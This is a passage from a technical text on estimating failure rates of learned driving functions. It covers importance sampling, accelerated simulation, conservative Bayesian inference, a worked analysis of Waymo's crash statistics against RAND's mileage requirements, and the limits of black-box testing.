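Suppose the function also misses some pedestrians on wet roads under a low sun, without any cut-in. This adds another 10⁻⁶ to the failure rate, so the true rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶. The tester should expect 0.1 such failures among the 100,000 tests without a cut-in, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

In nine runs out of ten, the estimate stays near 10⁻⁶, half the true rate, and the calculated standard error stays near 10%. In the remaining runs, a single failure with a weight of 1.998 adds 10⁻⁵, and the estimate jumps to more than five times the true rate. The method is unbiased, meaning that the estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the experiment once will most likely underestimate the rate and be unable to tell from the standard error.

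By the zero-failure rule, 100,000 failure-free tests outside cut-ins bound the failure rate there at only about 3 × 10⁻⁵, thirty times the estimate. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁶ would take three million failure-free tests, as many as the tester would have needed without weighted sampling. Weighted sampling therefore saves tests only for the failures the tester suspected, and the tester has to assume that all others are negligible.

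Arief, Huang and colleagues prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) that this can happen systematically. In their example, a single input follows a standard normal distribution and the function fails at both extremes. If it fails above 4 and below −4, each side contributes 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate. A tester who knows only about the upper side draws inputs from the same distribution shifted to centre on 4, so half of them fail. The chance of drawing an input below −4 is then about 6 in 10¹⁶. For any feasible number of tests, the estimate will be about half the true rate, with a small measured error.

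Some algorithms search for the failure regions automatically. The cross-entropy method starts with a milder event, such as stopping close to the pedestrian, and shifts the sampling distribution towards real failures in steps, but it can lose a region along the way. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) compares such methods on a problem with three failure regions, using 10⁸ plain samples to establish the true failure rate. One existing method missed the third region, and its estimate was clearly biased. The paper's own method draws more samples far from the centre, so it is more likely to find the third region.

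Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound instead. They train a classifier on a first batch of results to define a region that contains every failure, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region. A poor classifier only makes the region too large and the bound pessimistic. The guarantee that the region contains every failure depends on orthogonal monotonicity, the condition that making any input worse never turns a failure into a pass. This is plausible for the load on a bridge, but neural networks can violate it. For example, the driving network that Mozumder and colleagues tested failed less often behind green trucks than behind green vehicles in general.

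For the braking function, the precaution that takes the least effort is to search the whole operational design domain for failures before choosing q. If the search finds any failure outside cut-ins, a q concentrated on cut-ins is too narrow. The weighted tests should still include a good share of ordinary demands, and if the function fails on even one of them, the tester should start again with a wider q.

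### Accelerated tests of driverless cars

A drive is a long sequence of moves by other road users, and its weight is the product of the weights of all the moves. If a tester doubles the probability of the observed move at 20 successive steps, the drive's weight is (1 ÷ 2)²⁰, or about one millionth. When weights vary this much between drives, the estimate becomes unstable, and the instability grows roughly exponentially with the number of variables.

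In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues keep most of the weights at 1. The simulated cars around the vehicle under test normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a probability set by a neural network. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, with a reward designed to minimize the variance of the final estimate. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and the network learns nothing from them, so the researchers removed these moments from the training data. In one experiment this eliminated 99.3% of the time steps.

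They then counted the tests needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%, which takes about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in the learned traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
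| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

On the tracks, a Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware drove among virtual cars. Nobody can run 21 million track tests to check the result, so the evidence for the method comes from simulation. On the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million drives in ordinary traffic and 3.15 million in the learned traffic. The raw crash rates per drive were 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in ordinary traffic and 3.21 × 10⁻³ in the learned traffic. After weighting, the rates, types and severity of crashes matched to within the precision of the experiment.

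This comparison also exposed a faulty version of the method. When the network learned from traffic it controlled, crashes became increasingly frequent during training, yet the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A tester who judged the method by the number of crashes it produced would have preferred the faulty version. Feng and colleagues could detect the error because they had a reference result from ordinary traffic. A tester can get such a reference with relatively few tests by first trying the method on a deliberately bad system that crashes often.

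Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the approach to a newer version of Autoware in a simulated town. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, around 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. Accelerated testing was less important for such an unsafe system because it would crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles of ordinary traffic.

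Liu and colleagues set their simulated human drivers' error probabilities to match Michigan crash records, so the close agreement between the simulated and real crash rates (2.93 × 10⁻⁶ against 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile) is not an independent check. They chose which moves to make more frequent by predicting crashes from the way human drivers respond. If the vehicle under test fails in a situation that people handle easily, the method doesn't make that situation more common, so testing can again miss an unsuspected failure outside cut-ins.

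They also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, bypassing its perception. The crash rate is therefore not evidence about how a camera network performs. To test the braking function this way, a tester would need a simulator that produces realistic images as well as realistic pedestrians.

### Reaching failures through near misses

In subset simulation, the stepwise method that the carmaker in Song and colleagues' study already uses, the probability of a collision is a product:

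P(collision) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(collision | Aₖ)

A₁ might be stopping less than 5 metres from the pedestrian, A₂ less than 4 metres, and so on. The tester sets the distances so that about one run in ten at each step reaches the next, and starts new runs from slight variations of those that reached it. Six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give an overall probability of 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 independent runs per step, the 6,000 runs would give a relative standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need almost 19 million runs to achieve the same error.

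The runs are not fully independent, because many descend from the same few survivors. The tester assumes that the survivors at every step represent all the routes to a collision. If every survivor at the third step involves a cut-in, later steps will probably include no low-sun failures. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples per step can make the estimate substantially wrong. A good check is to repeat the whole chain from different random starts. Estimates that differ by much more than 23% suggest that some chains missed a route.

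Extrapolation goes further and estimates the collision rate without observing a collision. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics first used for events such as floods, provides a standard curve for the tail of a distribution. If the car stops closer than some threshold distance, the probability that it ends up at least y metres below that threshold is approximately

(1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The tester fits σ, which sets the scale, and ξ, which sets how quickly the tail thins out. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

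Suppose the car stops within 3 metres of the pedestrian in 100 of 10,000 simulated demands. Let σ be 0.434 metres, so that when ξ = 0, stops become ten times rarer with each metre closer to the pedestrian. The table shows the results for three values of ξ.

| ξ | Expected stops within 2 m | Expected stops within 1 m | Estimated collisions per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7 | 0.2 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
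| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

A tester who counts ten stops within 2 metres and one within 1 metre can't rule out any of the three curves. The curves' collision rates span a factor of more than 600, and the target of 10⁻⁶ lies within that range. More near misses narrow the range, and the tester can check the fit by predicting the number of stops within 1 metre from only those between 2 and 3 metres.

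This check can't test the underlying assumption that collisions are a continuation of near misses. As braking gets later, the gap to the pedestrian shrinks gradually. But if the network never detects the pedestrian, the car doesn't brake at all, so the outcome goes from a comfortable stop to a full-speed collision with no close calls in between. In the illustrative results for different definitions of failure, 2 of the 11 failures were of this kind, and extrapolation from stopping distances would leave them out. A better measure for them might be the longest run of images in which the network misses the pedestrian, since a run of ten suggests that a run of twenty is possible. If a search finds collisions that no near misses resemble, the tester should drop the extrapolation.

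### Counting what was known before the tests

Unlike the zero-failure rule, Bayesian inference uses what the developers knew before the first test. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior distribution. But nobody can justify a complete prior. Assessors often pick a convenient mathematical shape, and when the tests produce no failures, that choice can largely determine the posterior.

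Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only a partial description of the prior. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on the failure rate of any real system. Infinitely many priors fit this description. Zhao and colleagues prove which of them gives the lowest posterior confidence that the failure rate meets a required bound p, and report that confidence.

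The worst prior puts all its probability on two points. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident in a rate of at most 10⁻⁶, and the requirement is 10⁻⁴. The remaining 10% could lie anywhere above 10⁻⁶. If it lay at 10⁻², a few thousand passes would rule it out, and if it lay below 10⁻⁴, the function would meet the requirement anyway. The least favourable place is just above 10⁻⁴, where the function breaks the requirement but is still quite likely to pass. The 90% goes at exactly 10⁻⁶, the highest rate the assessor's statement allows. After n passes and no failures, the posterior confidence is then at least

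θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ ln[(1 − 10⁻⁶) ÷ (1 − 10⁻⁴)] ≈ 7,500

The classical 95% bound needs about 30,000 passes. The saving depends entirely on the prior.

| Prior confidence in 10⁻⁶ | Passes needed for 95% posterior confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no tests, so a regulator should examine the prior carefully. Testing also can't support a bound stricter than ε, however many demands the function passes, because the worst prior can put 90% of its probability at exactly 10⁻⁶ and the other 10% just above it.

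### Two meanings of 95% confidence

The classical figure means a function that breaks the requirement would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the function meets the requirement, and it is valid only for someone who accepts the prior.

If the assessor's worst-case prior is exactly right for 1,000 functions, 900 good ones fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and 100 bad ones at just above 10⁻⁴. After about 7,500 tests, 893 of the good functions and 47 of the bad ones have passed every test. Only 5% of these 940 functions are bad, so the assessor can be 95% confident that any one of them is good. Each bad function had a 47% chance of passing, so the classical confidence from the same tests is only 53%. If only half the functions had been good, almost a third of those that passed would be bad.

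The assumed 90% confidence therefore takes the place of the missing 22,500 tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems verified in a similar way, on simulation, or on simple conventional safety subsystems that back up the learned component. A camera network alone has no obvious source for such confidence. A radar that can stop the car independently of the camera might provide one, if its own record is good enough.

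A failure during the tests is the clearest sign that the prior was wrong. If the rate really were 10⁻⁶ or less, the chance of any miss in 7,500 demands would be below 1%. A miss greatly increases the number of demands CBI requires. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the floor, where a failure is almost impossible, so a miss shifts nearly all the belief to the bad rate. With the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ that Zhao and colleagues use in their examples, the assessor needs about 261,000 demands with one miss to reach 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴, compared with about 47,400 under the classical rule. CBI requires fewer demands if the assessor can justify a higher floor.

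When a network is retrained, the old version's record counts for little if there is real doubt about whether it still applies. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough to show that a driverless car is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that a new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed.

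The formula also assumes independent tests. Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign some probability to failures clustering, and they find that further clean tests can then eventually lower confidence. In the most pessimistic case, every test in the series has the same outcome, perhaps because the simulator draws all pedestrians too clearly. Such a series would usually produce a long clean run, so a clean run supports this explanation as well as the favourable one. Confidence keeps rising only if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults, and even then only up to a limit. With 70% confidence in faultless software and 10% in clustering, that limit is 87.5%. Few assessors would claim that a pedestrian detector is faultless, so they need to make the tests more varied before running more of them.

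### Building a failure rate from small regions

Dong and colleagues get more evidence from each labelled image by testing the inputs around it. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate, for each cell, the probability Opᵢ that a real input falls in it and the share λᵢ of its inputs that the network gets wrong. The overall failure rate is the same weighted sum as in stratified testing, Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ.

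Opᵢ is estimated from a smoothed map of operational data, and λᵢ by testing the network on many slightly altered inputs. A black-box tester can do this because it needs only the network's outputs. The method uses very small cells so that each altered input doesn't have to be labelled separately. In the image datasets that earlier researchers examined, images with different correct labels always differed by some minimum amount, so all inputs in a small enough cell should have the same label.

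Most cells contain no labelled data, however. For those, Dong and colleagues treat the network's own majority answer as correct. If the network misses a pedestrian everywhere in a cell, the majority answer is wrong too, and the cell is counted as having no failures. If such cells make up 1% of demands, the true failure rate is at least 10⁻², but these cells add nothing to the estimate.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on artificial datasets, in which the network classifies points on a square.

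| Dataset | Cells | Estimated failure rate | 97.5% upper bound | Error on test points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 0.489% | 0.490% | 1.80% |
| Sparse training data | 62,500 | 0.829% | 0.832% | 8.00% |
| Dense training data | 250,000 | 0.525% | 0.525% | 0.79% |

The test error of all three networks was above the upper bound on the failure rate, almost ten times higher with sparse data. If the test points follow the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues assume of their data, the test error is an estimate of the failure rate. Empty cells are a likely reason for the gap, since sparse data leave more of them. The upper bounds are also less than 1% above the estimates, because they include only the uncertainty from sampling, not from the assumptions.

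Images have far too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues compress the images with an autoencoder, estimate the operational profile in the compressed space, and test the cells around a random sample of images. For pictures of everyday objects, this took about 6.7 seconds per cell, so 3,000 cells would take under six hours. Each cell contains versions of the same picture with slightly altered pixels, so it covers camera noise, but a pedestrian in different clothes falls in another cell.

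As a simple check, a tester who has several thousand demands drawn from real use should compare the method's bound with the failure rate on those demands, and reject the bound if the failure rate is clearly higher.

### Checking the assumptions in a new place

All these calculations rely on a description of real conditions, which may not match the conditions a car meets when it is sold in another region. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) test for this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They treat the camera and its network as a black box and use recorded runs to estimate an interval for the probability of each kind of perception error. They combine these intervals with the known control software to compute a worst-case probability that the system stays safe. They then collect data in the new environment and use Bayesian inference to calculate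 the probability that the error rates there still fall within the intervals.

For the example car, the interval for the share of pedestrians missed at 30 metres might be 5% to 9%. If the network misses 20 of 100 in a new city, the true rate there is almost certainly outside the interval. If it misses 7 of 100, and all rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate lies within the interval is only about 56%. With 70 misses in 1,000, the probability rises above 95%.

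Peper and colleagues tested the check on a simulated waypoint-following task and on a car that has to climb out of a valley using camera images. It reliably separated familiar environments from changed ones. The check requires a known controller and vehicle dynamics, which a carmaker usually has for its own brakes even when the camera unit comes from a supplier.

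## Miles driven by driverless cars as a worked case

Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles on public roads for these formulas to be applied to real figures. Counting their crashes is a black-box test of the whole car, because it uses only the car's behaviour. In 2016 there was still little data, as Google's 55 test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles by themselves and had been in 11 crashes. That year Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND.

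### RAND's calculation

Kalra and Paddock used human drivers as their benchmark. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Under the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse requires 3.00 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death.

Estimating a driverless fleet's death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 8.8 billion miles if the fleet's rate matches that of human drivers. The margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96 ÷ √x of the count, so the fleet would have to record (1.96 ÷ 0.20)², or about 96, deaths.

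Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles would show that the cars are safer than people. If H is the human rate and λ the cars' true rate, the number of miles is

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, n is 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842, n falls to 5 billion, but the test then has only a 50% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement.

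| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (human rate 77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

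A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the smallest mileage in the deaths column and about 500 years to cover the largest. Kalra and Paddock called this "an impossible proposition" if the aim is to demonstrate the cars' safety before releasing them.

### Counting the deaths

Waymo runs driverless taxis in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is more than every figure in the injuries column and slightly less than the smallest figure in the deaths column.

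At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce an average of 2.96 deaths, and the chance of none would be 5.2%. Even a record with no deaths would therefore have fallen short of 95% confidence that the death rate was below the human one, though by less than a week's driving at Waymo's current pace. The mileage needed rises from 275 million with no deaths to about 435 million with one and about 578 million with two.

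Companies must report crashes of automated cars to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found no fatal crash in these reports through the end of 2024. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists one in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. The news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* says the federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026 contain one death. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car.

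These sources leave out February to May 2025 and June 2026, so two is a minimum. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, but its category "serious injury or worse" includes them. Its published rates and reductions imply about three such crashes in total, which suggests a maximum. Unless Waymo is still waiting for the police report on another fatal crash, its cars have been in two or three.

Both known cases count, although in each someone else drove into the Waymo. Waymo counts every crash in which something touched one of its cars in traffic, whoever was at fault, and classifies the crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. It leaves out crashes without contact and crashes into its parked cars, because police databases leave out such vehicles too.

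RAND's benchmark counts deaths per mile, so it doesn't match a count of the crashes one company's cars were in. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person, there has been one death in 200 miles, but each car has been in a fatal crash after 100. The company's count has to be compared with the same count for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues report 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the urban areas where Waymo operated, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is twice RAND's figure.

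At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. The evidence suggests fewer deaths but does not reach 95% confidence. The calculation is rough, because the human figure covers whole urban areas and all kinds of vehicle. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

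### Injuries

For less severe outcomes, the miles are more than sufficient.

| Crashes per million miles, through June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The middle row corresponds to about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Chance can't explain that gap, so the comparison depends on whether the benchmark is fair. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, the kind the example car's braking function is meant to prevent, against a benchmark of 93.

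Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, which excludes freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so the researchers weight each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Stratified testing corrects for a different operational profile in the same way.

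The any-injury benchmark also includes an allowance for unreported crashes, since NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this allowance, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The other two benchmarks have no such allowance, which probably makes them too low and the comparison slightly unfair to Waymo.

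Results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

### Independent analyses

People and companies report different kinds of crashes, and Teoh and two colleagues tried to correct for this. Until mid-2025, companies had to report almost any contact, and the files include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

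Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The two analyses report similar relative reductions but different crash rates. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for people, a reduction of 81%. Both rates are about 40% of Waymo's own figures. The choice of benchmark matters more in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark, weighted towards the dense districts and adjusted upward for unreported crashes, is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes across the whole urban area and got 1.27. The resulting reductions are 90% and 76%, respectively.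 A different benchmark could plausibly shrink the reduction further, but it is large with both of these.

Teoh and colleagues still had to get the mileage from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. The share of crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share that involved only one vehicle was also much smaller. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was hit. Human drivers, as a group, hit and are hit equally often. This mix cannot show whether driverless cars crash less overall, but it is consistent with cars that keep their distance and rarely turn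 in front of others.

Both analyses depend on descriptions written by the companies. Jang had a language model read them and code each crash, then checked its answers against separate data fields that record where the vehicles touched. These fields showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached that conclusion from the text in only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to how the operators frame events. The descriptions also left out the airbag in 20 of 112 crashes in which one had deployed. This weakness matters less for Waymo's own comparison, which uses the data fields for injuries and airbags, but the companies fill those in too.

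### The limits of the comparison

Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, with nobody inside to be hurt, and calculated that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good answer about how often the cars crash, but the reduction in injuries is still partly due to empty cars.

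The benchmark also covers all human drivers, including those who are drunk, distracted or in old cars, so it suits estimates of how road safety changes when driverless taxis replace average driving. A regulator might instead ask whether the taxis are as safe as a sober driver in a new car. Waymo has no mileage data for sober drivers, but it cites an insurance study covering about 25 million miles. Bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars alone would not close the gap.

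A more serious limit for a tester is that the 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software. Jang's insurance paper, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), treats each release as an abrupt change in risk. Waymo defends pooling the miles because splitting them weakens the statistics, and notes that most of them are recent.

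Counting each version's miles separately weakens the evidence more for deaths than for injury crashes. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If one version had driven all of them without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be 3.00 ÷ 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times RAND's figure for human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes over the same distance, so a version that had lost its advantage on injuries could be detected within weeks. A useful bound on the death rate requires pooling miles across versions, with the same reservation as for any retrained network.

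### Failures outside the average

Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them, but some of the most worrying behaviour occurred there. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that on a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane just beyond the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got past. A little over two minutes after the car stopped, an SUV trying to go round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

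Nothing touched the Waymo, so the contact rule would exclude this crash from the statistics even if they covered freeways. The rule is reasonable for a fair comparison, but it leaves out harm that a car causes without contact, such as by stopping in the wrong place.

The same review covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of these look like the other driver's mistake, but a few may have followed unnecessary braking. One car stopped for a possible emergency vehicle that may not have existed, which would make it a case of ghost braking. The average counts such a crash like any other, so it does not reveal the fault.

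In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (Fortune, 2026) reports that several of Waymo's driverless cars later entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Waymo said that the cars had caused no collisions or injuries. Crash counts include an entry into a closed road only if it leads to a collision, so workers may be put at risk many times before the count rises.

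Recalls provide similar evidence. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (The Verge Today, 2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 and that further incidents of the kind it was meant to prevent followed. The article also describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in federal crash data. Carscoops reported that Waymo announced two more safety recalls on the same day in November 2026. One of them still had no fix at the end of the month.

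None of this contradicts the 82%, because a weakness in a rare situation barely changes an average. To repair the weakness, engineers need data on individual incidents, which can come from any road and need not involve a crash.

### Was it impossible?

Critics have objected to RAND's assumption of 100 test cars. In a 2025 exchange on an engineering mailing list, Derek Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and called the 400-year figure silly.

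Waymo's growth partly supports the objection. Waymo (2026) put its pace at more than 4 million miles a week, about ten times that of RAND's hypothetical fleet. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take more than 40 years, and 11 billion more than 50.

The assumed 20% improvement matters as much as fleet size. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths than people, in line with the injury results, a test over 578 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that they beat RAND's benchmark. Waymo could reach that distance around the end of 2027. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take more miles, about 44 billion, because a safer fleet drives farther before reaching the 96 deaths the estimate requires. A regulator can therefore expect to learn whether the cars are safer than people years before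 getting a precise estimate of their death rate.

But RAND said only that the proof was impossible before release, and a bigger fleet doesn't remove that obstacle. Strigini (2025), replying to Jones in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, distinguishes arguing that a vehicle is safe enough for mass use from asking whether one already in mass use has proved safe. Aviation authorities face the first problem whenever they certify a new airliner, because it could be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers find the design faults.

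In 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars covered 74,000 miles there without a human driver. Human drivers would have had about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, so a record with no injury crashes would not have shown whether the cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers. An early insurance study that Waymo cites, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, found no bodily-injury claims over 3.8 million miles, but the cars first had to drive those miles on public roads, among people who had not agreed to take part in a test. Waymo judges each software release in advance against its own acceptance criteria, and does not claim to use its crash record for that approval. It uses the miles driven afterwards to check whether its judgement was sound.

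## Failures that testing from outside can miss

A tester can define the failure carefully, draw demands from a well-estimated profile and use a reliable oracle, and still miss a weakness triggered by a condition that hardly ever occurs in the tests but later becomes common in use. Suppose the network misses every pedestrian under LED street lamps that flicker in step with the example car's camera. Such lamps light one demand in 100,000 when the tester runs 10,000 demands drawn from the profile, and the car passes them all. The city then replaces half of its street lamps with these LEDs. Since a fifth of all demands occur on lit streets at night, the LEDs now light one demand in ten.

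Those passes bound the failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. The bound was correct under the old profile, because the lamps added only 10⁻⁵ to the rate. Now the function misses one pedestrian in ten. Snow had a similar effect when the makers sold the car in a colder region, but they knew about snow and could test it separately, while nobody had listed flickering lamps.

### Two networks that no test tells apart

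Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how inaccurate any estimate must be in such a case. The argument compares a safe network with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except under one condition. Let ε be the probability that a random test meets the condition, δ the probability that a real demand meets it, and L the increase in failure rate under that condition. If the unsafe network always fails under the condition and the safe one never does, L is 1.

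1. On one random test, the two networks can give different results only if the test meets the condition, which happens with probability ε.
2. The chance that m independent tests all avoid the condition is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When they do, both networks produce the same results.
3. In use, the networks' failure rates differ by δ × L.
4. A tester who sees the same results has to give both networks the same estimate, so the estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

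From this, Srivastava derives a minimum for the average error, over many repetitions of the tests, on whichever network the tester estimates worse:

average error ≥ (δ × L ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

For the lamps, ε is 10⁻⁵, δ is 0.1, L is 1 and m is 10,000. The chance that no test includes a lamp is 0.905, so the error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. This minimum is 23 times the target of 10⁻³, and no statistical method can lower it.

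The true minimum error is even higher. A tester who has met no lamp can minimize the worst-case error only by estimating a rate of 0.05, halfway between the two networks' rates, which is wrong by 0.05 for both. No lamp appears in 90.5% of test series, so the average error is at least 0.045. In practice, the tester would report a rate close to zero, which is right for the safe network and wrong by 0.1 for the unsafe one.

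| Tests | Chance of meeting a lamp at least once | Srivastava's minimum average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.009 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 0.000001 |

If each test has probability ε of meeting the condition, it takes about ln 20 ÷ ε tests to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, or about 300,000 tests when ε is 10⁻⁵. A simulator that runs one test a minute would take about 30 weeks. If the simulator's designers never included flickering lamps, ε is zero and no number of tests will be enough.

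The small errors at the bottom of the table are only minimums, and the actual error can be large. After 300,000 tests the tester would expect to see three misses, all under the new lamps. Those misses reveal the weakness, but the measured failure rate is still 10⁻⁵. Only someone who knows the city's plans for its street lamps can work out that the rate will rise to 0.1.

### How far the result applies

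Choosing each test based on earlier results, as a search does, may not help find a failure. Srivastava considers a failure condition scattered over the possible inputs without any pattern, so every test has the same small chance of meeting it, however the tester chooses. If that chance is 10⁻⁵, a search of 10,000 tests has at most a 10% chance of finding the condition.

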